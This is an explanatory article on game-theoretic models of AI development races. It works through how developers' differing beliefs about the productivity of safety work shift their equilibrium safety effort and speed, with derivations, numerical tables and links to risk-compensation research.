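# How Disagreement About the Productivity of Safety Work Changes Safety and Speed in an AI Race

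## The race, the safety choice and the disagreement

In an AI race, several developers, which may be companies or states, compete to be the first to build a very capable AI system. The winner gets most of the prize, but an accident could hurt everyone, including the developers that lost. Each developer therefore divides its resources between making its system more capable and making it less likely to cause a disaster. Game theorists have modelled this choice since at least 2013. In the simplest models, the developers agree about what safety work achieves, but real developers may disagree. One may think that a modest amount of testing removes most of the danger, while another thinks that the same amount removes very little. Each may know the other's view and still keep its own.

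### Why a developer would cut safety

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that AI & Society published in 2016. In its model, n teams compete. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". For example, e = 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

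A short calculation shows the incentive to reduce safety. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than a rival winning, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its risk of disaster if it wins rises by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e·n). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both had chosen full safety.

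Game theorists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post from the GitHub account that holds the code for the main model below, gives a starker example. Each of two firms can take a risky action that triples its own payoff but has an independent 1/2 chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and its rival expects 0.5. If both take it, each expects 0.75. Each firm does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and end up worse off than if both had played safe.

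There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on the opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The race was a stylised game, so the result supports the direction of the incentive but not its size among real developers. It also suggests that underestimating the danger is not the only reason people make unsafe choices.

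Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot represent disagreement about how productive safety work is, because teams directly choose s, the probability of avoiding disaster. A team that picks s = 0.8 knows it has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Developers can be wrong about safety only if the model separates their safety effort from the probability that results from it.

### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

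That something is a production function, a formula that turns resources into output. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy a single input, compute, at a price r per unit, and divide it in two. X_s is safety effort and X_p is speed effort. All developers choose at the same moment, and they choose once. The two efforts yield performance p and safety s:

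p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

B is the productivity of speed effort, and A, the focus of what follows, is the productivity of safety effort. The exponents α and β set how fast returns diminish. At α = 0.5, a developer needs four times the safety effort to double s. The safety-performance trade-off θ sets how much harder a system becomes to secure as it gets more capable. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect safety, while at θ = 1, doubling performance halves s. θ can also be negative, which would suit a market where only safe systems perform well. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars as an example.

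Substituting the first formula into the second gives s = (A/B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ). If a developer multiplies both efforts by c, it multiplies its safety by c^(α−θβ). So increasing both efforts in proportion makes a developer safer only if α is larger than θβ.

Jensen and colleagues chose power laws because experiments had shown neural-network performance scaling with compute in roughly that way. They had much less evidence for the safety equation, only results on some safety benchmarks, so its form is best read as a convenient assumption.

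The quantity s is not a probability. It is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and the corresponding chance, written σ_i for developer i, is

σ_i = s_i / (1 + s_i)

Odds of 5 mean a 5/6 chance of a safe outcome. Since A multiplies the odds, s, doubling A always doubles s. This raises the chance of a safe outcome a lot when it starts near one half, but hardly at all when it starts near 1.

Performance matters only by comparison. Developer i wins with probability

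q_i = p_i / Σp_j

which is its share of everyone's performance. This is a contest success function, the rule that turns performance levels into chances of winning, and it drops Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the top score wins for certain. The case for leaving room for luck comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*: research outcomes are partly random, so a weaker team always has some chance of getting there first. Their own rule is a different one, in which the gap between the performance levels counts and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead is worth. Under the share rule only the ratio counts, and if both developers double their performance the odds of the race stay where they were.

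What remains is to say who can cause the disaster. Jensen and colleagues work with two rules. Under winner-only risk, just the winner's system can do harm, and the overall chance of a safe outcome is the average of the developers' safe chances, weighted by their chances of winning:

σ = Σ q_j · σ_j

Under independent risk, every developer can cause the disaster whether or not it wins, and all of them have to avoid it:

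σ = σ_1 · σ_2 · … · σ_n

The winner-only rule fits dangers that begin when someone uses the finished system, while independent risk fits accidents during development, which can happen before anyone wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the anthrax outbreak that a Soviet weapons laboratory caused in Sverdlovsk. Independent risk also makes safety a public good, since every developer benefits equally from any developer's precautions and so has a reason to leave the spending to others.

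The winner of a race without a disaster gets a prize of 1 and the losers get 0. After a disaster nobody gets the prize and developer i pays a disaster cost d. Its expected payoff under winner-only risk is

u_i = σ_i · q_i − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s,i + X_p,i)

and under independent risk σ takes the place of σ_i in the first term.

The model leaves out several things, some of which matter later. The prize does not grow with performance, so a developer without rivals would have no reason to hurry. Developers cannot enter or quit the race. They also have no fixed budget, so a developer can buy more safety and more speed together if it is willing to pay. By contrast, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, so putting more into speed leaves less for safety.

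### One set of numbers

Take two developers with A = 10, B = 1, α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, a disaster cost of d = 1 and a price of r = 0.02. Both put 1 unit into safety. Developer 1 puts 1 unit into speed and developer 2 puts in 4. (These efforts make the arithmetic easy; they are not an equilibrium.)

Performance is then 1 for developer 1 and 2 for developer 2, so their chances of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. Developer 1 has safety odds of 10, or a 90.9% chance of being safe. Developer 2 spent just as much on safety, but its more capable system is harder to secure, so its odds are 5 and its chance of being safe is 83.3%.

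Under winner-only risk, the overall chance of safety is 1/3 × 0.909 + 2/3 × 0.833 = 0.859, so the chance of disaster is 14.1%. Under independent risk, with everything else the same, the chance of safety is 0.909 × 0.833 = 0.758, so the chance of disaster is 24.2%.

Developer 1's payoff under winner-only risk is 0.303 − 0.141 − 0.040 = 0.122. If it raises its speed effort to 4 to match its rival, it wins half the time, its safe chance drops to 83.3%, and the chance of disaster rises to 16.7%. Even so, by its own reckoning, its payoff increases to 0.417 − 0.167 − 0.100 = 0.150.

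### What the developers disagree about

The analysis so far assumed that developers know A = 10. Jensen and colleagues then let the developers hold different beliefs about the parameters, especially A. The true A is still the same for everyone, but developer i believes it is A_i and maximises the payoff it calculates using A_i. An overestimator has an A_i above the true A, and an underestimator has one below it. Each developer knows exactly what the others believe.

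Because A is the same for every developer, a developer's belief about it applies to its rival's safety work as well as its own. A developer that overestimates A thinks that everyone's precautions, including its own, work better than they do. Suppose developer 1 in the example believes A is 5 and developer 2 believes it is 20. With the efforts unchanged, they and a well-informed observer would calculate as follows.

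| Value of A used | Safe chance of developer 1 | Safe chance of developer 2 | Chance of disaster, winner-only risk | Chance of disaster, independent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (developer 1's belief) | 83.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 40.5% |
| 10 (the truth) | 90.9% | 83.3% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| 20 (developer 2's belief) | 95.2% | 90.9% | 7.6% | 13.4% |

The middle row shows actual safety, and the other two show perceived safety. Developers act on the values in their own row, but the safety that results is the value in the middle row.

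How much a developer's opinion of its rival matters depends on the risk rule. Jensen and colleagues do not write the payoffs out this way, but for two developers, i and j, a little algebra turns the winner-only payoff into

u_i = (1 + d) · σ_i · q_i + d · σ_j · q_j − d − r · (X_s,i + X_p,i)

and the independent-risk payoff into

u_i = σ_i · σ_j · (q_i + d) − d − r · (X_s,i + X_p,i)

In the winner-only version, the rival's chance of being safe, σ_j, appears only multiplied by d, which is what a developer loses in a disaster beyond the prize. If d = 0, the developer's opinion of its rival's safety doesn't affect its choices. In the independent-risk version, σ_j multiplies the whole benefit of racing, so that opinion always matters.

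With the disagreement, a set of efforts is still a Nash equilibrium if no developer can raise its payoff by changing its efforts alone, but each developer now calculates its payoff with its own A_i. Developer 1 predicts developer 2's efforts by solving developer 2's problem with A_2, because developer 2 will act on that belief. It then uses A_1, which it takes to be true, to judge what those efforts will lead to. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed its equilibria numerically.

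A developer's belief about safety work can change its decision about speed. With the true A of 10, developer 1 gained by raising its speed effort from 1 to 4. If it believes that A is 5, it calculates a payoff of −0.008 for staying at 1 and −0.029 for moving to 4, so it stays at 1. This example covers only one move at one set of numbers.

Economists call this kind of situation open disagreement. The players start from different prior beliefs, know each other's priors, and each think the others are wrong. This definition follows Bonomi (2025), *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, which studies co-workers who disagree about how productive a technology is. Jensen and colleagues do not use the phrase, but their assumptions amount to the same thing in a game played once.

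Rational people can agree to disagree if their priors differed from the start. Bonomi points out that Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem does not apply to them. The theorem covers people who start with the same prior and differ because they have seen different evidence. Once their conclusions are common knowledge, those conclusions must be the same. If neither side has private evidence, a developer also learns nothing from a rival's opinion. In the model of managers and employees in Van den Steen (2008), *Authority versus Persuasion*, players who meet someone with another belief "simply accept that people sometimes disagree". Whether real developers could keep disagreeing for long as evidence about safety methods comes in is a separate question.

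### Cases that look similar

This disagreement is most easily confused with a real difference in skill, partly because of the notation. In the published safety equation, A has the subscript i because developers may in principle differ in their actual productivity. Here, A_i always means a belief. If developer 2 truly had a productivity of 20 and developer 1 had 10, both would have safety odds of 10 in the example. Everyone would agree on those odds, and the true chance of disaster under winner-only risk would be 9.1%. If developer 2 only believes that A is 20, its actual safety odds are still 5.

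Developers can also differ in the disaster cost d. Two developers with the same A_i but different values of d agree that the chance of disaster is 14.1%, but one assigns a higher cost to it. In a later post on the same blog, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, raising one player's d leads that player to choose more safety, and its rival also becomes slightly safer because it faces less competition. Better evidence about safety methods could in principle settle a dispute about A, but it would not remove a difference in d, which is a difference in stakes.

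Much of the earlier literature on races is about private information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and find that the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, their formulas give a disaster risk of 1/2 in that case and 2/3 in the other two. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model includes luck, find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In all of these cases, the teams share a correct view of how capabilities are distributed, and a team that learned a rival's private information would revise its estimate, whereas teams that disagree openly have no private information to learn from each other.

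A developer might instead think that only its own safety work is unusually good. The closest model is in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), which studies contests where each player's chance of winning is its share of the total impact. An overconfident player in that model multiplies the impact of its own effort by some λ greater than 1 and judges its rivals correctly. As in the model above, players see that their opponents are mistaken, trust their own judgement, and understand what everyone believes. But the overconfidence concerns winning rather than safety, and it applies only to the player's own effort, whereas the shared-A belief applies to both developers. If developer 2 credited only itself with a productivity of 20, it would put the chance of disaster at 9.1% under winner-only risk and 17.4% under independent risk. With the shared-A belief, its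 estimates are 7.6% and 13.4%, because it overrates developer 1's precautions as well. Results about overconfident contestants therefore do not carry over to this model unchanged, even though "overconfident" is a natural word for an overestimator.

### Why the low belief counts as safety-conscious

Jensen and colleagues call the developer with the lower A_i the safety-conscious one because, having less faith in safety work, it thinks a given level of safety takes more effort. Suppose developer 2 has a performance of 2 and wants safety odds of 5. If A is 10, it needs 1 unit of safety effort. It will think it needs 4 units if it believes A is 5, but only a quarter of a unit if it believes A is 20. A developer that overestimates A by enough may think safety takes almost no effort.

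Jensen and colleagues say that this is only one notion of safety-consciousness, and they treat a high d as another. The label also describes a developer's belief. It would describe behaviour if developers bought whatever effort they needed to meet fixed safety targets, but developers in the model have no targets. A developer that thinks safety is expensive may buy more of it to make up for the small effect of each unit, or buy less because the effect is so small.

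## How a developer's belief changes its own safety effort

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's safety effort first rises and then falls as A_i, its belief about the productivity of safety work, increases from a very low value. A developer that thinks safety work is less productive may therefore put in more effort or less, depending on where its belief starts. Under winner-only risk, effort peaks where the developer thinks its own system has an even chance of being safe.

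To isolate this effect, hold both developers' speed efforts fixed. Performance and the chance of winning, q, then stay constant, and the developer chooses only X_s. (A belief about safety work changes speed as well, but that is a separate effect.)

### The effort formula

The developer's own safety effort, X_s, affects only two terms of the winner-only payoff, the benefit q·(1+d)·σ and the cost r·X_s. Here σ means σ_i, calculated with A_i. The rival's safety is in a separate term that doesn't depend on X_s, so with speed fixed, the developer's opinion of its rival's precautions doesn't affect its own safety effort.

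The formula takes three steps.

1. The safety odds s are proportional to X_s^α, so a little more effort raises them at the rate α·s/X_s.
2. Since σ = s/(1+s), a small rise in the odds raises σ at the rate 1/(1+s)². Multiplying the two rates gives α·s/(X_s·(1+s)²), which equals α·σ(1−σ)/X_s.
3. The developer buys effort until the last unit is worth its price: q·(1+d)·α·σ(1−σ)/X_s = r.

Rearranging gives

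X_s = (α/r) · q · (1+d) · σ(1−σ)

This formula follows from Jensen and colleagues' payoff function, though they don't state it. It must hold in any equilibrium with positive safety effort, at that equilibrium's value of q. Jensen and colleagues checked their own claims numerically at a finite number of test points, as they explain in their appendix.

The belief A_i enters only through σ. The product σ(1−σ) is 0 when σ is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at σ = 1/2. It remains to check that σ rises with the belief, since σ depends on X_s as well. Write M for α·q·(1+d)/r. Substituting the effort formula into the equation for the odds gives

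s^(1−α) · (1+s)^(2α) = A_i · p^(−θ) · M^α

For α up to 1, the left side increases with s, so a higher belief A_i always means higher perceived odds. As A_i goes from near zero to very large, σ rises towards 1, and effort first rises and then falls. The maximum effort is M/4, which doesn't depend on A_i. The developer's belief only determines which side of this maximum its effort is on and how far below it.

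A higher A_i raises the value of another unit of effort by making it remove more of whatever danger is left, but also lowers that value by making the developer think less danger is left. The first effect is larger when perceived safety is low, because plenty of danger remains, and the second is larger when perceived safety is high.

### Five beliefs and their efforts

The case α = 1, θ = 0 has an exact solution. Let K = q·(1+d)/r, the value of being safe divided by the price of effort. The equation for the odds becomes (1+s)² = K·A_i, so s = √(K·A_i) − 1. Dividing by A_i gives

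X_s = √(K/A_i) − 1/A_i

whenever that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose that q = 1/2, d = 1 and r = 1/4, so K = 4.

| Belief A_i | Safety effort | Perceived safety | Gain in σ per extra unit of effort, starting from 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 87.5% | 0.06 |

The last column shows why nobody goes beyond 1 unit. Extra effort is worthwhile only if it raises σ by more than 1/K, or 0.25, per unit. At an effort of 1, a developer with a belief of 1 expects exactly that much. Developers with beliefs of 0.25 and 16 both stop short of 1, the first because it thinks more effort would raise σ too little, and the second because it thinks σ has little room left to rise.

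The peak doesn't sit at a fixed belief. Setting s = 1 in the equation for the odds puts it at

A_i = p^θ · (4/M)^α

A bigger disaster cost or a lower price of effort raises M and moves the peak to a lower belief, while a smaller chance of winning moves the peak to a higher belief. So the same belief can affect a leader differently from a developer that is unlikely to win. In the table, a developer with a belief of 0.5 and a 1/2 chance of winning buys 0.83 units of effort. If its chance of winning were 1/4, K would be 2 and it would buy none.

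The numbers used earlier to introduce the model (α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, d = 1, r = 0.02) lie well past the peak. When developer 1 puts in 1 unit of speed effort against its rival's 4, so that q = 1/3, its best safety effort is 1.86 if it believes A is 5, 1.25 if it believes the true value of 10, and 0.82 if it believes A is 20. Its safety effort peaks at 4.17 units when it believes A is about 0.49, roughly a twentieth of the true value. So for most plausible errors in this example, a developer that believes safety work is less productive does more of it. That fits the label "safety-conscious", which Jensen and colleagues attach to a low A_i, but at beliefs far enough below 0.49 the label would describe a developer that puts hardly any effort into safety.

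Effort also falls less than it would with a fixed safety target. When developer 1's belief rises from 10 to 20, it cuts its effort by about a third instead of three quarters. It uses part of the supposed improvement to reduce effort and the rest to increase perceived safety.

### When safety work looks hopeless

The developer with the zero in the table spends nothing on safety, even though it believes that its system, if it wins, is certain to cause a disaster. Its decision depends on how much of the danger a unit of effort removes, and it thinks a unit removes hardly any. With α = 1 and θ = 0, the first unit of effort raises σ at the rate A_i, so it is worth q·(1+d)·A_i and costs r. If A_i is no more than 1/K, even that unit isn't worth its cost, and later units do less.

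Whether the developer ever chooses exactly zero safety effort depends on α. When α is below 1, the first small amount of effort is extremely productive, so the developer always makes some, though it may be very little. In the α = 0.5 example, a belief of 0.01 leads to about 0.03 units of effort, compared with a peak of 4.17. When α is above 1, small efforts achieve almost nothing by themselves, so the developer makes no effort until its belief is high enough to make a large programme worthwhile, and then its effort jumps. At α = 2, it jumps straight from zero to the peak.

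The same logic appears in a model with no race. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a society should give up to lower a one-time risk of extinction from AI. In that model, the best amount is zero if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the removable risk, is below 1. At Jones's baseline values, the product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the society should spend nothing. In later slides, Jones sums up the cases for not investing as "Little risk, or not much can be done". An outsider who saw only the spending could not tell which of the two reasons applied. The best amount is zero in 33.1% of Jones's 10 million simulations, but that figure reflects the wide ranges from which Jones drew the parameters and is not an estimate of how likely safety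 work is to be futile.

Field evidence from health shows that some people do give up in this way. In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2018) randomly assigned people in Malawi to receive information about HIV risks. A 1% increase in believed risk reduced sexual risk-taking by 2.3% among those with the lowest initial risk beliefs, but increased it by 2.9% among those with the highest. Someone who thinks infection is all but certain sees little point in precautions. The University of Michigan's *Fatalism and its Effect on Behavior* reports that Kerwin found fatalistic responses in 14% of the sample, the people with the highest risk beliefs. This suggests that the low end of the curve can occur in practice, although the study varied beliefs about the danger rather than the productivity of precautions, and its subjects were individuals, not companies.

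### How far the result depends on the formula

Jensen and colleagues had little evidence for treating s as the odds of safety, so it matters whether another formula would give the same hill. Let z = A_i·X_s^α be the amount of effective safety work, as the developer sees it, and let perceived safety be some increasing function F(z). (Fixed performance only rescales A_i, so it can be left out.) At a given effort, the value of a little more effort is proportional to A_i·F′(z). Differentiating with respect to A_i shows that a higher belief raises effort if and only if

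−z · F″(z) / F′(z) < 1

The left side measures curvature, or how quickly returns diminish. A developer with more faith in safety work puts more effort into it as long as a 1% increase in effective safety work lowers the return on the next unit by less than 1%. The cost of effort doesn't appear in the condition, so it also covers cases where each unit costs more than the last, provided the developer's best effort lies at a smooth interior optimum.

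For the odds formula, F(z) = z/(1+z) and the curvature is 2z/(1+z). The curvature reaches 1 at z = 1, where perceived safety is one half.

An alternative is F(z) = 1 − exp(−z), under which each unit of effective work removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. The curvature is then z, and the turning point is at 1 − 1/e, or 63%. With α = 1 and K = 4, effort is ln(4·A_i)/A_i, and the five beliefs in the table give efforts of 0, 1.39, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.26. Effort still rises and then falls as A_i increases, but the peak is higher and the slopes are steeper.

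Jones's model uses this exponential form, and the best level of spending in it rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, the best spending is 7.2% of GDP a year. If it would eliminate 50%, the best spending is 15.8%, and at 80% it drops back to 12.5%. The curvature condition implies that spending peaks when it removes 63% of the removable risk, and in Jones's middle case it removes 67%, just past that point. Jones assumes that society knows how effective the spending is, whereas here a developer has a belief that may be wrong. The calculation is the same because decision-makers can only act on what they believe.

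If safety is linear in effort, F(z) = z, the curvature is zero and there is no turning point short of complete safety. When each unit of effort costs more than the last, effort rises with belief until the developer believes it has reached complete safety. Beyond that point, a stronger belief reduces the effort it thinks it needs to stay there. With α = 1 and a constant cost per unit, the developer makes no safety effort if A_i is below 1/K and chooses complete safety if A_i is above it.

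The linear case is an exception only because F reaches a ceiling. For any smooth F, whatever its formula, more faith must reduce effort over some range of beliefs. The condition above amounts to z·F′(z) increasing with z. If that product never fell, F would have to grow at least as fast as a logarithm and would eventually pass 1, which a probability can't do. A similar argument near z = 0 shows that more faith must also raise effort over some range, though the exact location of the peak depends on the formula.

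Two of the 2026 race models can't show the effect because their developers don't choose safety effort. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose only how fast to develop, while safety progresses at a rate they don't control. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's compute. Gan's hazard formula still provides another check. Safety knowledge S multiplies the rate of catastrophe by e^(−S), which in a simple one-period version gives F(z) = exp(−H·e^(−z)), where H is the hazard before any further safety work. Gan's baseline catastrophe probability of 75% corresponds to H = ln 4, which puts the turning point at a perceived safety of 73%.

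That number is higher partly because this developer starts at 25% rather than at zero. It reaches the turning point after removing about 64% of the risk that safety work could remove, close to the 63% of the plain exponential. The starting point matters a lot when applying this to a real company. In the formula of Jensen and colleagues, a developer that does no safety work is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so one that puts its risk at 5% must be far past the turning point. In Jones's model, the risk is only 1% with no mitigation, so a society with a 99% chance of survival can still be short of the turning point. If some safety comes free, what matters is the share of the removable risk that the developer thinks it has removed, which can't be inferred from its stated chance of disaster.

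The effect also depends on what the developer is wrong about. Jensen and colleagues describe a high A_i as a belief that safety is cheap. But if a developer actually underestimated the price r, its effort would always rise with the size of the mistake, because a lower r makes every unit a better buy without making the system seem any safer. Research on overconfidence in contests shows the same difference. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris report that in a 2011 model by Ludwig and colleagues, where an overconfident player underestimates the cost of its effort, overconfidence increases effort. In their own work, where the player overestimates what its effort achieves, overconfidence can raise or lower effort.

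That second result is algebraically the same as the one for safety, because a developer working on safety is in effect competing against the disaster, and its belief in the productivity of safety work plays the part of confidence. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, study a player whose perceived chance of winning is x/(1+x), where x is the player's inflated impact divided by its rival's. For a given effort by the rival, more confidence raises the player's effort when its perceived chance is below one half and lowers it above that. The most the player would ever spend doesn't depend on its confidence, just as M/4 doesn't depend on A_i. Their later paper gives an example in which five equally overconfident players compete for a prize of 1. Each spends 0.16 if they judge themselves correctly, 0.25 if each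 thinks its effort counts four times as much as it does, and 0.21 if the factor is nine. Spending peaks at 0.25 because each player then thinks it has an even chance of winning.

### When either developer can cause the disaster

Under independent risk, the developer gets the benefit of its precautions only if its rival is safe too. The same three steps, applied to the independent-risk payoff, give

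X_s,i = (α/r) · (q_i + d) · σ_j · σ_i · (1−σ_i)

The new factor is σ_j, developer i's perceived chance that the rival is safe. A higher A_i also raises σ_j, which gives developer i an extra reason to put effort into safety, because its own precautions are less likely to be wasted. For identical developers with the same belief, effort is proportional to σ²(1−σ), which peaks when each developer's perceived chance of being safe is 2/3. The perceived chance that both are safe is then 4/9, or about 44%.

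If only developer i's belief changes and the rival's effort stays fixed, the turning point is at σ_i = 1 − σ_j/2. This is again 2/3 when the two developers seem equally safe, 1/2 when the rival seems perfectly safe, and close to 1 when the rival seems almost sure to cause a disaster. In that last case, more faith in safety work raises effort over nearly the whole range, but the effort is small because precautions are worth little to a developer that expects its rival to cause a disaster anyway.

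*Safety and performance with competing managers* plots solutions under independent risk with α = β = 1 as the true A rises for both developers, and finds that safety increases at every price. This is consistent with a falling effort curve because the plotted safety is the odds s, the output of safety work. A developer can get higher odds from less effort when each unit of effort actually achieves more.

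## How the belief changes speed

A developer with more faith in safety work usually also moves faster. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, this happens for two reasons. First, a developer that expects its system to be safe also expects to enjoy the prize if it wins, so it values winning more. Second, where higher performance makes a system harder to secure, a developer that thinks its system is nearly safe sees little harm in going a bit faster. In models where safety research takes time, faith in safety work can also be a reason to slow down, because productive safety work may be worth waiting for.

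### The speed formula

With two developers under winner-only risk, a little more speed effort X_p raises developer i's chance of winning, lowers the safety of its own system if θ is positive, and costs r per unit.

1. The chance of winning, q, rises at the rate β·q(1−q)/X_p.
2. If developer i wins, it expects σ_i − (1−σ_i)·d. If it loses, it expects −(1−σ_j)·d, because its rival's system can still cause a disaster. The difference is M = (1+d)·σ_i − d·σ_j, the perceived gain from winning rather than losing. (This M is not the constant M of the effort formula.)
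3. Higher performance lowers the developer's own chance of being safe at the rate θβ·σ(1−σ)/X_p, where σ means σ_i. This matters only if it wins, so the expected loss is q·(1+d) times that rate.
4. The developer buys speed until the gain minus the loss equals the price r.

Rearranging gives

X_p = (βq/r) · [(1−q)·M − θ(1+d)·σ(1−σ)]

Like the effort formula, this follows from Jensen and colleagues' payoff function, though they don't state it. It holds in any equilibrium with positive speed effort. Since q and σ depend on X_p, finding the actual speed requires solving both formulas together.

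The belief A_i enters through both terms in the bracket. The term (1−q)·M is the value of the prize. If θ = 0 and the two developers are level, M equals σ, and speed effort is proportional to perceived safety. A developer whose perceived safety rises from 50% to 90% then puts 80% more effort into speed. But a developer that already thinks it is 90% safe can raise its speed effort by at most another ninth, because perceived safety cannot exceed 100%.

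The other term is the safety cost of speed. It contains σ(1−σ), the same product that determines safety effort, so it too shrinks once perceived safety is past one half. Substituting the effort formula makes the connection exact:

X_p = (β/r) · q(1−q) · M − (θβ/α) · X_s

For a given M and q, a developer that cuts safety effort by one unit raises speed effort by θβ/α units. When α = β and θ = 1, the developer replaces safety effort with speed effort one for one, and its total spending depends only on M and q.

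(If θ is negative, speed makes systems safer and the cost becomes a bonus. More faith in safety work shrinks the bonus too, once perceived safety is above one half.)

### Five beliefs and their speeds

This example again uses α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, B = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.02. If both developers correctly believe that A is 10, each puts 3.24 units into speed and 2.35 into safety in equilibrium. If developer 2 stays at those efforts and only developer 1's belief changes, solving the two formulas numerically gives the following best choices for developer 1.

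| Developer 1's belief A_1 | Speed effort | Safety effort | Total | Perceived safety of its own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.82 | 3.11 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 3.99 | 5.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.47 | 3.02 | 5.49 | 85% |
| 10 (the truth) | 3.24 | 2.35 | 5.59 | 89% |
| 20 | 3.98 | 1.72 | 5.70 | 93% |

Speed effort rises throughout the table, while safety effort rises and then falls. Between beliefs of 5 and 20, speed rises by about 1.5 units but total spending rises by only 0.2, so the developer is mostly moving resources from safety to speed. It does this because it thinks extra performance endangers it less. The greater value of the prize explains only the small rise in total spending. At beliefs of 1 and below, where perceived safety is low, the value of the prize matters much more, and a developer that loses faith in safety work also cuts its total spending.

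Letting speed vary also changes how pessimism affects safety effort. If two developers are level and share the same belief, the bracket in the speed formula is positive only when 1−σ is below 1/(2θ(1+d)), which is 25% here. If such developers doubt safety work, they slow down until they think they are at least 75% safe, since slower systems are easier to secure, and so they never reach the region where doubt reduces safety effort. A lone pessimist whose rival keeps racing can still reach it, as the first row of the table shows.

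### When more faith does not raise the prize

A stronger belief in safety work can lower M, because it makes the rival look safer too. Suppose d = 1 and a developer thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Then M is 1.90 − 0.70 = 1.20, which partly reflects the developer's wish to keep a less careful rival from winning. If the developer's belief A_i doubles and nobody changes their efforts, the two chances become 97.4% and 82.4%, and M falls to 1.13. For fixed efforts, M rises with the belief only if (1+d)·σ_i(1−σ_i) is greater than d·σ_j(1−σ_j). This condition always holds when the two developers seem equally safe or when d = 0, but it can fail for a careful developer facing a reckless one.

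Under independent risk this exception disappears. The same derivation gives

X_p = (β/r) · σ_i · σ_j · [q(1−q) − θ(q+d)(1−σ_i)]

When θ is zero or more, speed rises with either developer's perceived safety for a given q. Beating a dangerous rival no longer prevents the disaster, so a developer gains nothing by racing to stop that rival from winning. If the rival seems safer, a disaster seems less likely to destroy the prize.

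### Risk compensation

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, meaning that people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024) shows in *Notes on risk compensation* that the effect can be large even without a race.

In that model, other people do an amount S of safety work, and then a single lab chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the lab's payoff if it survives is C + k, where k is the value of life without AI compared with a catastrophe. The lab maximises e^(−C/S)·(C + k), so it picks C = S − k whenever that is positive. If k = 0, the chance of survival is 1/e, or 37%, no matter how much safety work there is. If k is positive and S is greater than k, more safety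 work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the lab's choice of C from 1 to 3 and lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%.

The full offset depends on the payoff growing without limit as capability grows. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic and expects that, if the payoff has an upper limit, more safety work typically first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. Once a lab is as capable as it would want to be if safety were no concern, further safety work doesn't make it speed up. By this reasoning, compensation is strongest where danger is holding people back a lot. Stock-car racing seems to fit, since driving slightly faster can noticeably improve the chance of winning, and studies have found large effects there. But many studies in other areas found little or no compensation. Trammell suspects that some of them missed slow responses,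 but the size of the effect in AI remains an open question. In 2024, Trammell guessed that safety worries were not yet restraining AI labs much but might later.

Competition gives developers another reason to take more risk when safety improves. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into a web app. In the group's hypothetical example, a breakthrough makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns about it. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

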